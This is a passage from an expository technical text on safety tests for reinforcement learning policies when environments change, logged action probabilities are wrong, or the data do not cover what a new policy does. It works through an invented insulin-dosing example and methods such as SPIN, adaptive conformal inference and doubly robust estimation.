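Consider two possible futures with the same past. In one, the harm rate stays at 2%. In the other, it jumps to 100% on the day after the test ends. The test records have the same probabilities in both cases, so any test passes the policy equally often in both. A test that respects a failure allowance of 5% in the second case can pass the policy at most 5% of the time, so it must also reject the policy at least 95% of the time in the first case, where the policy is safe. More data would not help. Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, draw the same conclusion: if change is arbitrary, future performance could lie anywhere between the extremes, whatever the data show. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of a chain of decisions.)

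Earlier work usually assumed that the environment changes only a little at a time. Chandak and colleagues calculated what this assumption gives. Call one run of decisions, such as a day of dosing, an episode. A policy's performance is its expected total reward in an episode, where a reward t steps from the start counts γᵗ times its value and γ, the discount, is below 1. Rewards lie between −R and R. From one episode to the next, the probabilities of what follows any action change by at most ε_P (adding up the absolute changes), and the average reward for any action changes by at most ε_R. Then, over h episodes, the performance of any fixed policy changes by at most L × h, where

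L = γRε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ).

This is a Lipschitz bound, which limits the rate of change. The squared term arises because a small change in the transition probabilities alters which situations the policy encounters, by up to γε_P/(1 − γ) in total, and each of these changes affects the rewards, which also add up over the whole episode.

With γ = 0.99, R = 1, ε_P = 0.001 and no change in the rewards, L is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. Performance always lies between −100 and 100, so after 21 episodes, or three weeks if an episode is a day, the bound allows a fall from the best possible value to the worst. A guarantee built on this bound then no longer rules out any possible level of performance.

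Chandak and colleagues show that the bound is tight using an example in which γ is zero, which removes the squared term. The loss can also come close to the bound when that term is present. A patient who stays in a good state and earns 1 at every step has a total of 100. Suppose each step instead carries a 0.0005 probability of falling into a bad state that earns −1 forever. The probability of staying drops by 0.0005 and the probability of falling rises by the same amount, so ε_P is 0.001. The expected total drops to 90.6, a loss of 9.4. The bound allows a loss of 9.9, so a better proof could not tighten it much.

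### Testing a forecast

Chandak and colleagues instead make an assumption about performance itself. For every policy, they assume, performance follows a smooth curve over time, plus noise that is independent from one episode to the next:

performance in episode i = φ(i) · w + noise.

Here φ(i) is a list of fixed functions of time, such as sines and cosines of several frequencies, and w is the vector of their unknown weights. An ordinary safety test corresponds to a horizontal line, meaning no change over time. The SPIN algorithm (Safe Policy Improvement for Non-stationary settings) adapts the Seldonian procedure as follows.

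1. It splits the past episodes into a part for finding a candidate policy and a part for the safety test. The search looks for the policy whose forecast has the highest lower bound.
2. It uses importance weights to estimate, for each past episode, how the candidate would have performed in it. This turns a log of other policies' actions into a history of the candidate's performance.
3. It fits the curve to that history and extends it to the next few episodes.
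4. It measures the uncertainty of the forecast with a *wild bootstrap*. For each episode, it takes the gap between the estimate and the curve and flips its sign with probability one half. It adds the gaps back to the curve, refits and forecasts again. The safety test repeats this 500 times, and the spread of the forecasts gives a confidence interval.
5. It releases the candidate only if the lower bound on the candidate's forecast is above the upper bound on the fallback policy's forecast. Each bound gets half of the failure allowance. Otherwise the fallback stays in use while SPIN collects more data.

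SPIN needs the bootstrap because there is only one observed history, and some episodes give much noisier estimates than others. Flipping signs preserves each episode's noise level, whereas a standard t-test on the forecast would assume equal, normally distributed noise. The proof shows only that the interval has the right confidence level as the number of episodes grows without limit, so SPIN is quasi-Seldonian.

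A simplified version of this test, with a straight line and a fixed ceiling, would have stopped the insulin policy. It forecasts an average harm rate of 4% for the following year with a margin of about 2 points, so the upper bound is 6% and the fallback policy stays in place. The margin is nearly four times the margin from a t-test that assumes a constant rate, because small errors in the slope grow as the line is extended.

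SPIN sets no fixed limit on harm. It compares the candidate with the fallback, whose future performance is also unknown. If the old dosing rule would have a future harm rate of 8%, SPIN can release a candidate that would have a rate of 6%. That may well be the right decision, but it meets a weaker requirement than "harm stays below 5%". The example also shows a weakness in the original framework, which counts returning "no solution found" as safe even though the fallback can become unsafe when the environment changes.

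### Why slow change did the most damage

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommender system in which a user's interest in each product rose and fell with the seasons. The fallback policy was close to the best one for the first episode. They counted a violation when SPIN used a policy worse than the fallback. For each speed of change, they averaged results over 1,000 settings of the tuning parameters, with ten runs per setting.

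| Algorithm | No change | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety test that assumes stationarity | 0.0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| SPIN | 0.0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The stationary test exceeded its 5% target for violations by the most when the environment changed at the slowest speed tested. At higher speeds the rewards fluctuated more, which widened the confidence intervals, so the algorithm kept the fallback more often. Slow change distorted the estimates without adding enough noise to prevent updates. Violations must become less frequent again as the speed approaches zero, so the worst speed lies somewhere between no change and the faster speeds, but the experiment does not locate it.

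A slow trend can easily go unnoticed, as the insulin records show. At the assumed rates, about 15 of the 40 harmful days fall in the first half of the year and 25 in the second. If the harm rate had been constant, a split at least this uneven would have occurred by chance about 15% of the time, so an analyst comparing the two halves would have had little reason to object to the release.

*Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a system that keeps learning after release may commit safety violations while its environment changes faster than it can adapt. Slow change is the greater worry when a company relies on a single test of past records.

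SPIN's violation rate stayed much closer to the target but exceeded it at the two higher speeds, and with 10,000 runs, sampling error does not explain the excess. One likely cause is that the researchers deliberately varied the number of curves in φ, so the assumed trend was often only roughly right. SPIN also reuses old test data in later safety tests, which breaks the assumption that the test records had no influence on the candidate. Its gains over the fallback were larger than the stationary test's whenever the environment changed (0.28 against 0.12 at the slowest speed, on a normalised scale). In a diabetes simulator with oscillating insulin sensitivity, the two algorithms made similar gains, but only SPIN kept violations near 5%.

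SPIN's assumptions are considerable:

- Outside causes drive the change, and the system's own past actions play no part in it.
- Performance has no sudden jumps. A damaged robot, a new sensor or a new task would break this assumption.
- The pattern of the past, such as a seasonal cycle, continues into the future.
- The log contains the true action probabilities, and the behaviour policy gave every action at least some minimum probability.

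Chandak and colleagues suggest checking the curve with a goodness-of-fit test before using the method. The test can reveal a poor fit to past data, but a good fit cannot rule out a future jump.

### Using only recent data

A simpler response to change is to discard old records. If the insulin company keeps only the last month, it has about 167 patient-days, 5 of them harmful. The estimated rate is 3%, close to the true current rate, but the Hoeffding margin grows to 9.5 percentage points and the policy fails the safety test. Keeping a longer period would shrink the margin, but the estimate would then be more out of date.

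Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, found that even a short window can bias the estimate so much that the confidence interval is invalid. They instead train a model on old records to predict the reward of each action. The estimate is the model's average prediction for the candidate's actions, plus a weighted average of its errors on new records. If the old records are misleading, the predictions are poor, but the new records correct for this, and the main effect is a wider interval. The paper also adds a regression that rescales the old predictions to fit the new data, which introduces a bias that vanishes as the new sample grows.

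The method assumes that the environment stays constant within known intervals, such as a week, and changes only between them. It estimates the policy's value in the current interval, so a company that wants a guarantee for next year must also make an assumption about next year's environment.

### A guarantee about the long-run average

*Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) guarantees a limit on how often a system errs over a long period, without forecasting the change or assuming anything about how the data arise. The system must make a series of predictions and find out after each one whether it was right.

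Take the hypothetical alarm that warns patients of dangerous days, and let the target be misses on at most 5% of days. The alarm has an adjustable setting αₜ, the miss rate it aims for on day t. After each day it applies the rule

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − missₜ),

where α is the target, missₜ is 1 after a missed dangerous day and 0 otherwise, and η is a step size. With η = 0.01, a miss lowers the setting by 0.0095, which makes the alarm more cautious, and any other day raises it by 0.0005. If the setting drops below zero, the alarm sounds every day. It then cannot miss, so the setting climbs again and never falls below −η. When one adds up the updates over T days, the intermediate settings cancel:

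total misses − αT = (α₁ − α_{T+1}) / η ≤ (α₁ + η) / η.

If the setting starts at 0.05, the right-hand side is 0.06/0.01 = 6. Over 2,000 days, the alarm misses at most 100 + 6 = 106 dangerous days, or 5.3%, no matter how the patients or their treatment change. The argument involves no probabilities, so there is no failure allowance.

However, the guarantee doesn't apply to any particular day or month. After 1,000 days without a miss, the setting has risen to 0.55. If the alarm then stops working properly, it could miss 58 dangerous days in a row before the setting falls below zero. That is 58 misses in 1,058 days, or 5.5%, which the formula permits. The long good period offsets the later misses in the average, but the patients harmed by those misses may not be the ones who benefited earlier.

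Gibbs and Candès also proved a result about shorter periods, but it needs three further assumptions: a known amount of shift, data from a hidden Markov model (a type of random process), and a fixed prediction model. Their follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), states that none of these can reasonably be expected in practice and removes all three. However, using the new result to bound short-term miss rates requires assuming that the probability of a miss varies smoothly with the setting.

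The argument for the long-run guarantee depends only on the record of misses, so researchers can improve the predictions without losing the guarantee. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) does this to respond sooner to change. With a fixed step size, the setting keeps moving even when the environment hasn't changed. According to *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026), steps that shrink suitably preserve the long-run guarantee and let the prediction threshold settle when the data are independent draws from one source.

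The method suits an alarm better than a dosing policy. An alarm can always avoid misses by warning constantly, though that would make it useless. No insulin dose is free of risk, since withholding insulin is also dangerous. The rule also adjusts only after a miss, so patients are harmed by the errors it uses to adjust.

### When the policy causes the change

In all the cases so far, the environment would have changed in the same way under any policy. But releasing a policy can change how people behave. During the supervised trial, for example, patients may have checked their blood sugar often because staff were watching. After the release, they may come to trust the automatic doses and check less, so low blood sugar goes unnoticed for longer, and records from before the release would not include this change.

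In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study this problem for predictions that influence the outcome they predict. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes it as a distribution shift in response to deployment. Retraining on new data, the usual response to a shift, can go wrong here. Suppose patients with a certain pattern of evening readings have a dangerous night 30% of the time, and the alarm warns them when it predicts a risk above 10%. Warned patients eat a snack, and their risk falls to 3%. When the company retrains the alarm on these nights, the new model predicts 3% and gives no warning, so the risk returns to 30%. The next retraining brings the warnings back, and the cycle repeats. Recording whether the alarm had sounded would solve the problem in this simple case.

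If the snack had reduced the risk only to 12%, the retrained alarm would have kept warning patients. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model *performatively stable*, meaning that it has the lowest expected loss of any model on the data that arise while it is in use. They prove that, under certain conditions, repeated retraining converges to a stable model with nearly minimal loss. But a stable model can still be unsafe, as this alarm is when it leaves patients with a 12% risk, more than twice the 5% ceiling. The framework also covers people who change their own data to get a better decision, but those who set out to defeat a system need separate treatment.

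In a sequence of decisions, each action can also change the environment for the next. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a robot that can do a daily task by walking, for a reward of 8, or by running, for a reward of 10. Running wears out the motors and slightly reduces all later rewards, including those for walking. If each run reduces later rewards by 1% (a figure chosen here for illustration), running every day gives a higher total reward than walking every day over periods of up to 47 days, and a lower total over longer ones. A forecasting method that attributes the decline to outside causes will favor running every day, because running always has the higher reward on the day itself, and this will make the damage worse.

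The OPEN method allows the environment to change but assumes that the way it changes is fixed. More exactly, it assumes that the distribution of a policy's performance in the next episode depends only on its performance in this one and on the policy that was actually in use. OPEN applies importance weights twice. The weights for the next episode estimate how the candidate policy would have performed in it, and the weights for the current episode correct for the effect of another policy's actions on what came next. OPEN then learns how performance in one episode depends on performance in the previous one and projects the candidate's performance forward.

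The weighted estimates are very noisy, and noise in the earlier value makes its effect on the later one look weaker than it is. OPEN therefore first predicts each value from still earlier ones, which removes much of the noise. In four simulated settings, with 30 trials for each speed of change, its forecasts were often much better than those of a method that accounts only for outside causes of change. They could still vary widely when change was fast.

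OPEN produces a single forecast without a confidence interval. Chandak and colleagues write that using it unchanged in safety-critical settings "would be irresponsible", and that practitioners may face a hard choice between a confidence interval that wrongly assumes stationarity and a better forecast without one. Forecasts based on past performance can also miss dangerous failures, such as when a motor wears down with no visible effect on performance until it breaks.

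### Correcting for the system's own actions

Conformal policy control, the method of Prinster and colleagues, deals with the part of the shift that comes from the system's own action probabilities, which it can weight exactly. With b for the trusted policy and c for the optimised one, the restrained policy takes action a in situation s with a probability proportional to

min( c(a | s), β × b(a | s) ).

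The cap β limits how much more often the system may take an action than the trusted policy did. A very small cap reproduces the trusted policy, and a very large one leaves the optimised policy unchanged.

In the earlier log, the candidate raised the share of higher-dose days from 20% to 40%, and its estimated risk was 2%. Suppose the company now wants an average risk of at most 2%. The conformal adjustment, which here adds one imaginary harmful record with the largest possible weight, raises the estimate to 2.1%. The company therefore starts with a small cap and raises it until the adjusted risk reaches 2%. This happens at a cap of about 1.72, which gives higher doses on 36% of days. The search stops at the first cap that fails because the risk may not rise steadily as the cap loosens.

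The system applies the cap by *rejection sampling*. It draws an action from the optimised policy and accepts it with probability β × b/c, or always if that number is above 1. If it rejects the action, it draws again. In the example, it accepts 86% of proposed higher doses and all lower ones, which produces the 36% share. Rejection sampling is useful for systems such as language models, which have too many possible actions to add up the capped probabilities. If the cap is small, drawing from the trusted policy and rejecting some of its actions wastes fewer proposals.

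Prinster and colleagues write that the method provably enforces the user's risk tolerance, but their theorem allows some excess. If B is the largest possible loss, then

expected loss ≤ α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how much the chosen cap changes, in relative terms, when one record is replaced by another. With α = 2%, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, the bound is almost 3%. A cap that is sensitive to single records can therefore matter a great deal when the tolerance is low. The theorem also requires exact weights. After several rounds of updating, exact weights are too expensive to compute, so the implementation approximates them.

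The experiments mostly tested the method at risk limits much higher than 5%. When an algorithm chose which records to learn from in three datasets, the method kept violations of an artificial constraint at the 20% target. In a search over a mathematical function with a 40% target, violations stayed well below the target, while a standard method exceeded it at every setting tried. In the hardest task, a small language model proposed sequences of symbols as a stand-in for designing biological molecules. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon invalid. Control with tolerances above 60% even led to slightly better designs, probably because the system spent fewer trials on invalid ones. These results are encouraging for exploration, but they provide little evidence about the low tolerances that medical dosing would need.

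In each of these tasks, a fixed rule determined which actions were violations, so the environment was stationary by design. The method needs both the environment and the mix of situations to stay the same. Prinster and colleagues recommend recalibrating if the mix begins to shift, which requires a way to detect the shift. If patients check their blood sugar less often because they trust the new policy, the weights are still correct, but the recorded outcomes no longer apply. The same problem occurs with the steady rise from 1% to 3%. The calculation treats the log's average of 2% as current, so the company sets the cap too loosely for the year ahead.

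## When the recorded action probabilities are wrong

Conformal policy control can weight its own actions exactly, but a safety test on old records depends on the action probabilities recorded for the behaviour policy. The test divides by b(a | s) to cancel the probability that the behaviour policy chose action a in state s. If the recorded value is wrong, the two don't cancel, and the error carries over into the estimated harm rate.

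Medical data often don't include action probabilities, because clinicians don't record how likely they were to choose a different dose. Raghu, Gottesman and colleagues (2018) point out in *Behaviour Policy Estimation in Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* that analysts then have to estimate the behaviour policy afterwards.

Software that records a probability for every action can still record the wrong probability. Suppose a program calculates a probability of 0.02 for some dose, and a guardrail raises it to 0.05 before the random draw. If the log keeps the 0.02, the weight is 2.5 times what it should be. *Fixed-Horizon Self-Normalized Inference for Adaptive Experiments* (Saco, 2026) therefore requires the log to hold the probability that the program passed to its randomisation device. Other errors arise when an update changes the dosing rule but not the logged values, or when staff override the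 chosen dose. Rounding matters most for rare actions. If 0.006 is rounded to 0.01, the weight for a candidate that always takes that action falls from 167 to 100, and if 0.004 is rounded to 0.00, the weight is undefined.

### Two wrong logs

Suppose the old software chose a higher or a lower dose with probability 0.5 each. The candidate policy always gives the higher dose, which causes harm on 8% of days. (All figures in the insulin example are invented.) During a shortage, nurses changed half of the higher doses to lower ones, regardless of the patient's condition. The true probability of a higher dose was therefore 0.25, but the recorded probability is still 0.5.

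Each higher-dose day gets a weight of 1/0.5 = 2 when it should get 1/0.25 = 4. Higher-dose days make up 25% of the log and 8% of them are harmful, so with unlimited data the estimate is 0.25 × 8% × 2 = 4%. The policy therefore passes even though its true harm rate is 8%.

A larger log makes this mistake more likely. With 2,000 days, the Hoeffding margin for weights of up to 2 is 5.5 percentage points, so the test usually rejects the policy for lack of data. With 60,000 days, the margin shrinks to 1 point and the policy passes about half the time, although the failure allowance is 5%. With many more days, it almost always passes.

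In a second hospital, the nurses lowered half of the higher doses for sick patients and raised half of the lower doses for healthy ones. The log again gives a probability of 0.5 for every patient.

| Patients | Harm from the higher dose | True probability | Recorded probability | Average weight | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sick | 15% | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.5% |
| Healthy | 1% | 0.75 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5% |
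| All, in equal numbers | 8% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 4.5% |

The candidate's true harm rate is again 8%, and with enough data it passes again. This time the recorded probability is correct on average.

### The size of the bias

Write q(a | s) for the recorded probability and h(s, a) for the true probability of harm when the patient in situation s receives dose a. The dose appears in the log with probability b and gets the weight c/q, so it adds b × (c/q) × h to the expected estimate. It should add c × h. Summing the difference over doses and averaging over situations gives

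bias = E_c[ (b/q − 1) × h ],

where E_c is the average over the actions that the candidate would take. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, derive an equivalent formula. In the first hospital, b/q is 0.5 everywhere, so the bias is −0.5 × 8%, or −4 points. In the second, it is the average of −0.5 × 15% and +0.5 × 1%, which is −3.5 points.

For a chain of decisions, the weight is a product, so the errors multiply. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (Farajtabar, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2018) shows that the single ratio b/q becomes the product of the ratios for all the decisions in the record. Suppose every recorded probability is 10% too high, such as 0.55 for a true 0.5. Each ratio is then 0.91. An 8% risk of harm over a day with three doses would appear as 6%, and an 8% risk over a week with 21 doses would appear as 1.1%.

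*Representation Balancing MDPs for Off-Policy Policy Evaluation* (2018) gives a bound on the bias that grows exponentially with the number of decisions, and an example in which the bias itself grows that fast. In the example, the estimated probabilities are wrong in the same direction at every step along the path that matters. This is a bad case, since errors in different directions can partly cancel.

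### The average-weight check

If the recorded probabilities are right and the data have coverage, the weights average 1 for any candidate policy, because multiplying b by c/b gives c, and the candidate's probabilities add up to 1. An average far from 1 is a warning. In the first hospital the average is 0.5, which reveals the error. Weighted importance sampling corrects the estimate there because it divides by the average weight, and 4%/0.5 is 8%.

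In the second hospital the average is exactly 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. The bias then equals the covariance between b/q and h. The estimate is therefore too low if the logged probability of the dose is too high mainly for patients whom the dose is likely to harm. This is plausible wherever careful staff steer vulnerable patients away from a risky treatment.

Saco describes a related audit, which groups records by their logged probability and compares it with how often the action occurred. Among records marked 0.5, the first hospital gave the higher dose only 25% of the time and the second gave it 50% of the time, so the second hospital passes this audit as well. Saco states that such checks can detect severe errors but cannot certify that a log is correct. Checking sick and healthy patients separately would expose the second hospital's error, provided the log shows who was sick.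 (If it doesn't, the patient's health is a hidden confounder, a problem for a later section.)

The check is even less useful if the company estimates the probability by counting doses in the log. In the second hospital, counting doses while ignoring health gives 0.5, so the average weight is 1 by construction. *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) makes this point about several standard diagnostics.

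The average weight can also differ from 1 when the recorded probabilities are correct. Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016), in *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods*, ran the check on over 100 million displays of adverts by the company Criteo, whose software had recorded its probabilities accurately. For a policy that chose products at random, the average weight was 0.982 for adverts with one product and 0.931 for adverts with two, and both 99% confidence intervals excluded 1. This is probably because some adverts with enormous weights were so rare under the old policy that too few occurred to bring the average up to 1. The researchers limited their later comparisons to adverts with one product.

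### Estimating the probabilities from the log

Estimated probabilities can give a more accurate result than the true ones. Hanna, Niekum and Stone (2018), in *Importance Sampling Policy Evaluation with an Estimated Behavior Policy*, explain that they correct for chance variation in how often each action was taken. Suppose the true probability of a higher dose is 0.5, but 520 of 1,000 days happen to have one, and 52 of those are harmful. With the true probability, the estimated harm rate for a candidate that always gives the higher dose is 52 × 2/1,000 = 10.4%. With the observed frequency of 0.52, it is 10%, the harm rate on higher-dose days. The estimated probability removes the error from having too many higher-dose days, but not the error from an unlucky number of harms on those days.

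In a small grid world, estimated probabilities improved every weighting method that Hanna and colleagues compared, but only when the probabilities came from the same records as the final estimate. Probabilities fitted to separate records gave larger errors than the true probabilities, especially in small samples. In two simulated robot tasks, probabilities estimated by a neural network reduced the average error, but in one task the reduction was not statistically significant.

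In the robot experiments, as the network fitted the logged actions more closely, it gave them higher probabilities. This made the weights smaller, and the estimates went from too high to too low. Low estimates were cautious there because Hanna and colleagues were estimating rewards, but a safety test that underestimates a harm rate could pass an unsafe policy.

Raghu and colleagues studied how accurate the estimated probabilities need to be. In a simulated navigation task with 15 steps, an average error of 0.06 in the probabilities could change the estimated value of a policy by more than 50%. They also studied intensive-care records of patients with sepsis, with 25 possible dose combinations of two drugs. The probabilities here need to be *calibrated*, meaning that clinicians took an action in about 30% of the cases where the model gave it a probability of 30%. A neural network was poorly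 calibrated, particularly for the sickest patients, of whom there were few. Its average total variation distance from the reference probabilities was 0.21 for the mildest cases and 0.43 for the most severe, compared with 0.13 and 0.20 for a simple method that looks up what clinicians did for the most similar patients.

The reference probabilities also came from similar patients, which favoured the simpler method. In a separate, more convincing comparison, Raghu and colleagues divided the patients into two sets, used the records of one set to estimate the average outcome in the other, and compared the estimate with the actual average. With weighted importance sampling, the mean squared error was 2.0 to 2.5 for the simpler method and 4.0 to 4.7 for the network.

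*Bellman Calibration for Marginalized Importance Weighting in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calibrates the estimated weights. This reduced the mean error in a policy's estimated value from 2.99 to 0.71 on D4RL, a collection of benchmark datasets, and from 0.176 to 0.110 on a pole-balancing task.

### Why a lower average error does not restore the guarantee

Mean squared error gives overestimates and underestimates equal weight, but a safety test fails only when its upper bound is below the true harm rate. Suppose two estimators have normally distributed errors. The first is unbiased and has a standard deviation of 1 point, so its mean squared error is 1. The second is 0.8 points too low on average and has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, so its mean squared error is lower, at 0.8² + 0.3² = 0.73. The usual 95% upper bound adds 1.645 standard deviations to the estimate. This bound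 is too low 5% of the time for the first estimator, as intended, but about 85% of the time for the second, because it adds only 0.5 points to an estimate that is on average 0.8 points too low.

Estimated probabilities can create this kind of bias. Hanna and colleagues prove that their estimator is biased, but that it converges to the truth if the model can represent the true behaviour policy. They also prove that its variance is no higher than with true probabilities once the sample is large enough, but leave small samples to future work. Fitting the probabilities to the test records also makes each weight depend on the other records, so Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies.

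Zhou, Hanna and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Paradox of Importance Sampling with an Estimated History-Dependent Behavior Policy*, took up the question of small samples. They studied models that estimate the probability of an action from the k previous steps as well as the current situation. A longer history lowers the variance in large samples but can increase the bias in small ones. For n records of T decisions each, their bound on the mean squared error has a variance term that shrinks like 1/n and a further term proportional to

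(k + 1) × C^(2T) / n^(3/2),

where C is the largest possible weight for one decision. If C is 2, each additional decision multiplies this term by four, and offsetting that takes about 2.5 times as many records.

Papers on high-confidence bounds generally state the requirement openly. *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (Chandak, Niekum and colleagues, 2021) bounds the whole distribution of outcomes instead of just the average, and the first limitation it lists is that the method needs the behaviour policy's action probabilities. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that the strong guarantees for weighting methods, including those that allow for an unknown behaviour policy, hold in the limit of large samples and under further assumptions about the data and the models.

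### Doubly robust estimation

A *doubly robust* estimator combines importance weights with a model that predicts harm. Let ĥ(s, a) be the predicted probability of harm, ĥ_c(s) its average over the candidate's actions, and y the recorded outcome, 1 for harm and 0 otherwise. The estimate is the average over the log of

ĥ_c(s) + (c/q) × (y − ĥ(s, a)).

The model supplies a first answer, and the weighted records correct it. The method for reusing old data in the previous section has the same form. Dudík and colleagues show that the bias is now a product of two errors:

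bias = E_c[ (b/q − 1) × (h − ĥ) ].

If either the probabilities or the predictions are exactly right, the bias is zero, which explains the name.

In the second hospital, a perfect model would bring the estimate back to 8% despite the wrong log. A fairly good model that predicts 12% for sick patients and 2% for healthy ones gives 7%, so the policy still correctly fails the test. If the model instead ignores health and predicts 8% for everyone, its average prediction is right. But the log has too few higher-dose days from sick patients, so the correction lowers the doubly robust estimate to 4.5%, the same as with weighting alone. Adding a model helps little when the same omission affects both the model and the recorded probabilities, which is likely if one team builds both from the same records.

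The doubly robust estimator was also inaccurate on the sepsis data when both its outcome model and its action probabilities had errors. In one comparison, Raghu and colleagues put half of the patients who had never received one of the drugs in one set and all other patients in a second set. The estimator then had a mean squared error of 3.90 with either method of estimating probabilities. The outcome model dominated the result, and better calibration did not reduce the error.

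*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends the method to sequences of decisions. Farajtabar and colleagues show that the bias then adds up over the steps, and that at each step the product of the two errors is multiplied by the ratios b/q from all earlier steps. A slightly wrong model can therefore produce a large bias late in a long record.

Dudík and colleagues give a bound that holds for any sample size, but it requires assumed limits on how far b/q can be from 1 and on the model's average error. However long the log is, the margin includes the product of these limits. If b/q can be off by up to 0.5 and the model by 2 points on average, as with the fairly good model above, the margin is always at least 1 point. Dudík and colleagues expect the bound to be too loose for most uses.

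Saco proves that when the recorded action probabilities are correct, the estimate is unbiased with any outcome model, however poor, as long as the model uses only records from before the case it predicts. A poor model just widens the confidence interval. Even with correct probabilities, that interval has the right error rate only in large samples.

### Building the error into the test

A company can allow for logging error if it can justify a limit on the error's size. If no recorded probability is more than κ times the true one, b/q is at least 1/κ, so the true harm rate is at most κ times the expected estimate. Multiplying the upper bound by κ therefore preserves the guarantee. With κ = 1.2 and a 5% ceiling on harm, the policy passes only if the original bound is below about 4.2%. Long records need very accurate logs because the errors from each decision can multiply. For a week of 21 doses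 with κ = 1.1 for each dose, the factor is 1.1²¹, or about 7.4, so a 5% ceiling on weekly harm requires an original bound below about 0.7%.

If the software also recorded the doses it proposed, both hospitals would do better to treat the proposal, instead of the dose the patient received, as the action. The recorded probability of 0.5 is then correct, because the software did propose each dose half the time. The test now estimates how much harm would occur if the candidate made the proposals and nurses could still change them. The result holds only if nurses override the candidate as they did the old software, which they may not do if they trust the candidate more.

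## When the data do not cover what the new policy does

Even a log with perfectly recorded action probabilities holds no information about a dose that nobody gave. This is why the safety test needs coverage. In symbols, for every situation s and action a,

if b(a | s) = 0, then c(a | s) = 0.

Ozisik and Thomas list this condition under its mathematical name, *absolute continuity*. It rules out actions that the old policy never takes, but it allows very thin data. If the old policy gave some dose once in a million days, the condition holds, although a log of 2,000 days will almost certainly not contain that dose. For their method of bounding the whole distribution of outcomes, Chandak and colleagues require slightly more: the old policy must take each of the candidate's possible actions with at least some minimum probability. But that minimum can be unknown and arbitrarily small, so this requirement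 does not settle how much data is enough.

### Counting harms or counting safe days

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the old insulin rule never gave a very high dose. The candidate gives one on 6% of days, picked at random, and otherwise chooses as the old rule did. The very high dose causes harm on 60% of the days it is given, and the other doses cause harm on 2%. The true harm rate is 0.06 × 60% + 0.94 × 2% = 5.5%, which is over the ceiling.

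Every logged day gets a weight of 0.94, so the weighted count of harms gives 0.94 × 2% = 1.9%, and with enough data the policy passes. If the company instead gives each safe day a reward of 1 and each harmful day 0, the weighted share of safe days is 0.94 × 98% = 92.1%. That implies a harm rate of 7.9%, and the policy fails. The days with the very high dose contribute zero to both sums, which counts them as safe in the first and harmful in the second. A test that puts a lower bound on a nonnegative reward is therefore conservative when coverage fails, while a test that counts harms can pass a dangerous policy.

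The average weight here is 0.94 instead of 1, so the check from the previous section would detect the gap. Weighted importance sampling would hide it by dividing by 0.94. The resulting harm rate is 2% under either way of counting, which is correct for the doses in the log but leaves out the dangerous one.

### When a dose is rare

Now suppose the old rule did give the very high dose, but only on 0.1% of days. The coverage condition holds, and each of those days gets a weight of 0.06/0.001 = 60. A log of 2,000 days contains two such days on average, and each one that ends in harm adds 60/2,000, or 3 percentage points, to the estimate. The estimate is right on average, but in a single log it will be near 1.9%, 4.9% or 7.9%, depending on whether zero, one or two of those days end in harm.

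About 30% of logs contain none of these harms. The remaining records in those logs vary little, so the estimate of 1.9% looks precise and a t-test puts the upper bound at about 2.4%. The test therefore passes this unsafe policy about 30% of the time, although the allowed failure rate is 5%. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the log, has the same weakness because it cannot add harms missing from the log. Hoeffding's inequality remains valid, but with weights of up to 60 its margin is 164 percentage points.

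A common remedy is to *clip* the weights, which means replacing any weight above some limit with the limit. With a limit of 10, Hoeffding's margin is six times smaller, but the average estimate falls from 5.5% to 2.5%, so the policy passes once the log is large enough. Clipping can only lower the total of whatever the test counts. This makes it cautious when the test counts safe days and dangerous when it counts harms. (Clipping also has a use against tampering, which a later section covers.)

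### Long records and effective sample size

Coverage shrinks much faster when a record contains many decisions. Suppose the candidate takes an action with probability 0.6 where the old rule took it with probability 0.5. The ratio of these probabilities is only 1.2, but a record with that ratio at each of 50 decisions has a weight of 1.2⁵⁰, or about 9,100. Reducing Hoeffding's margin to 3 points would then take about 140 billion records.

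The *effective sample size* is a standard measure of how much of the data an estimate really uses. For weights w₁ to wₙ it is

(w₁ + … + wₙ)² / (w₁² + … + wₙ²).

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is n, the number of records. If 900 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, it is about 92, because that one record carries a tenth of the total weight.

The effective sample size can be high even when the data do not cover what the new policy does. When the very high dose is absent from the log, every weight is 0.94 and the effective sample size is the full 2,000. If the dose is rare and the log contains two days with it, the log is more informative, but the effective sample size drops to about 450.

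### Learned treatment for sepsis

Treatment of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is an example of coverage in real records. Doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented the AI Clinician, which used intensive-care records to learn how to dose both. It sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 dose combinations every four hours.

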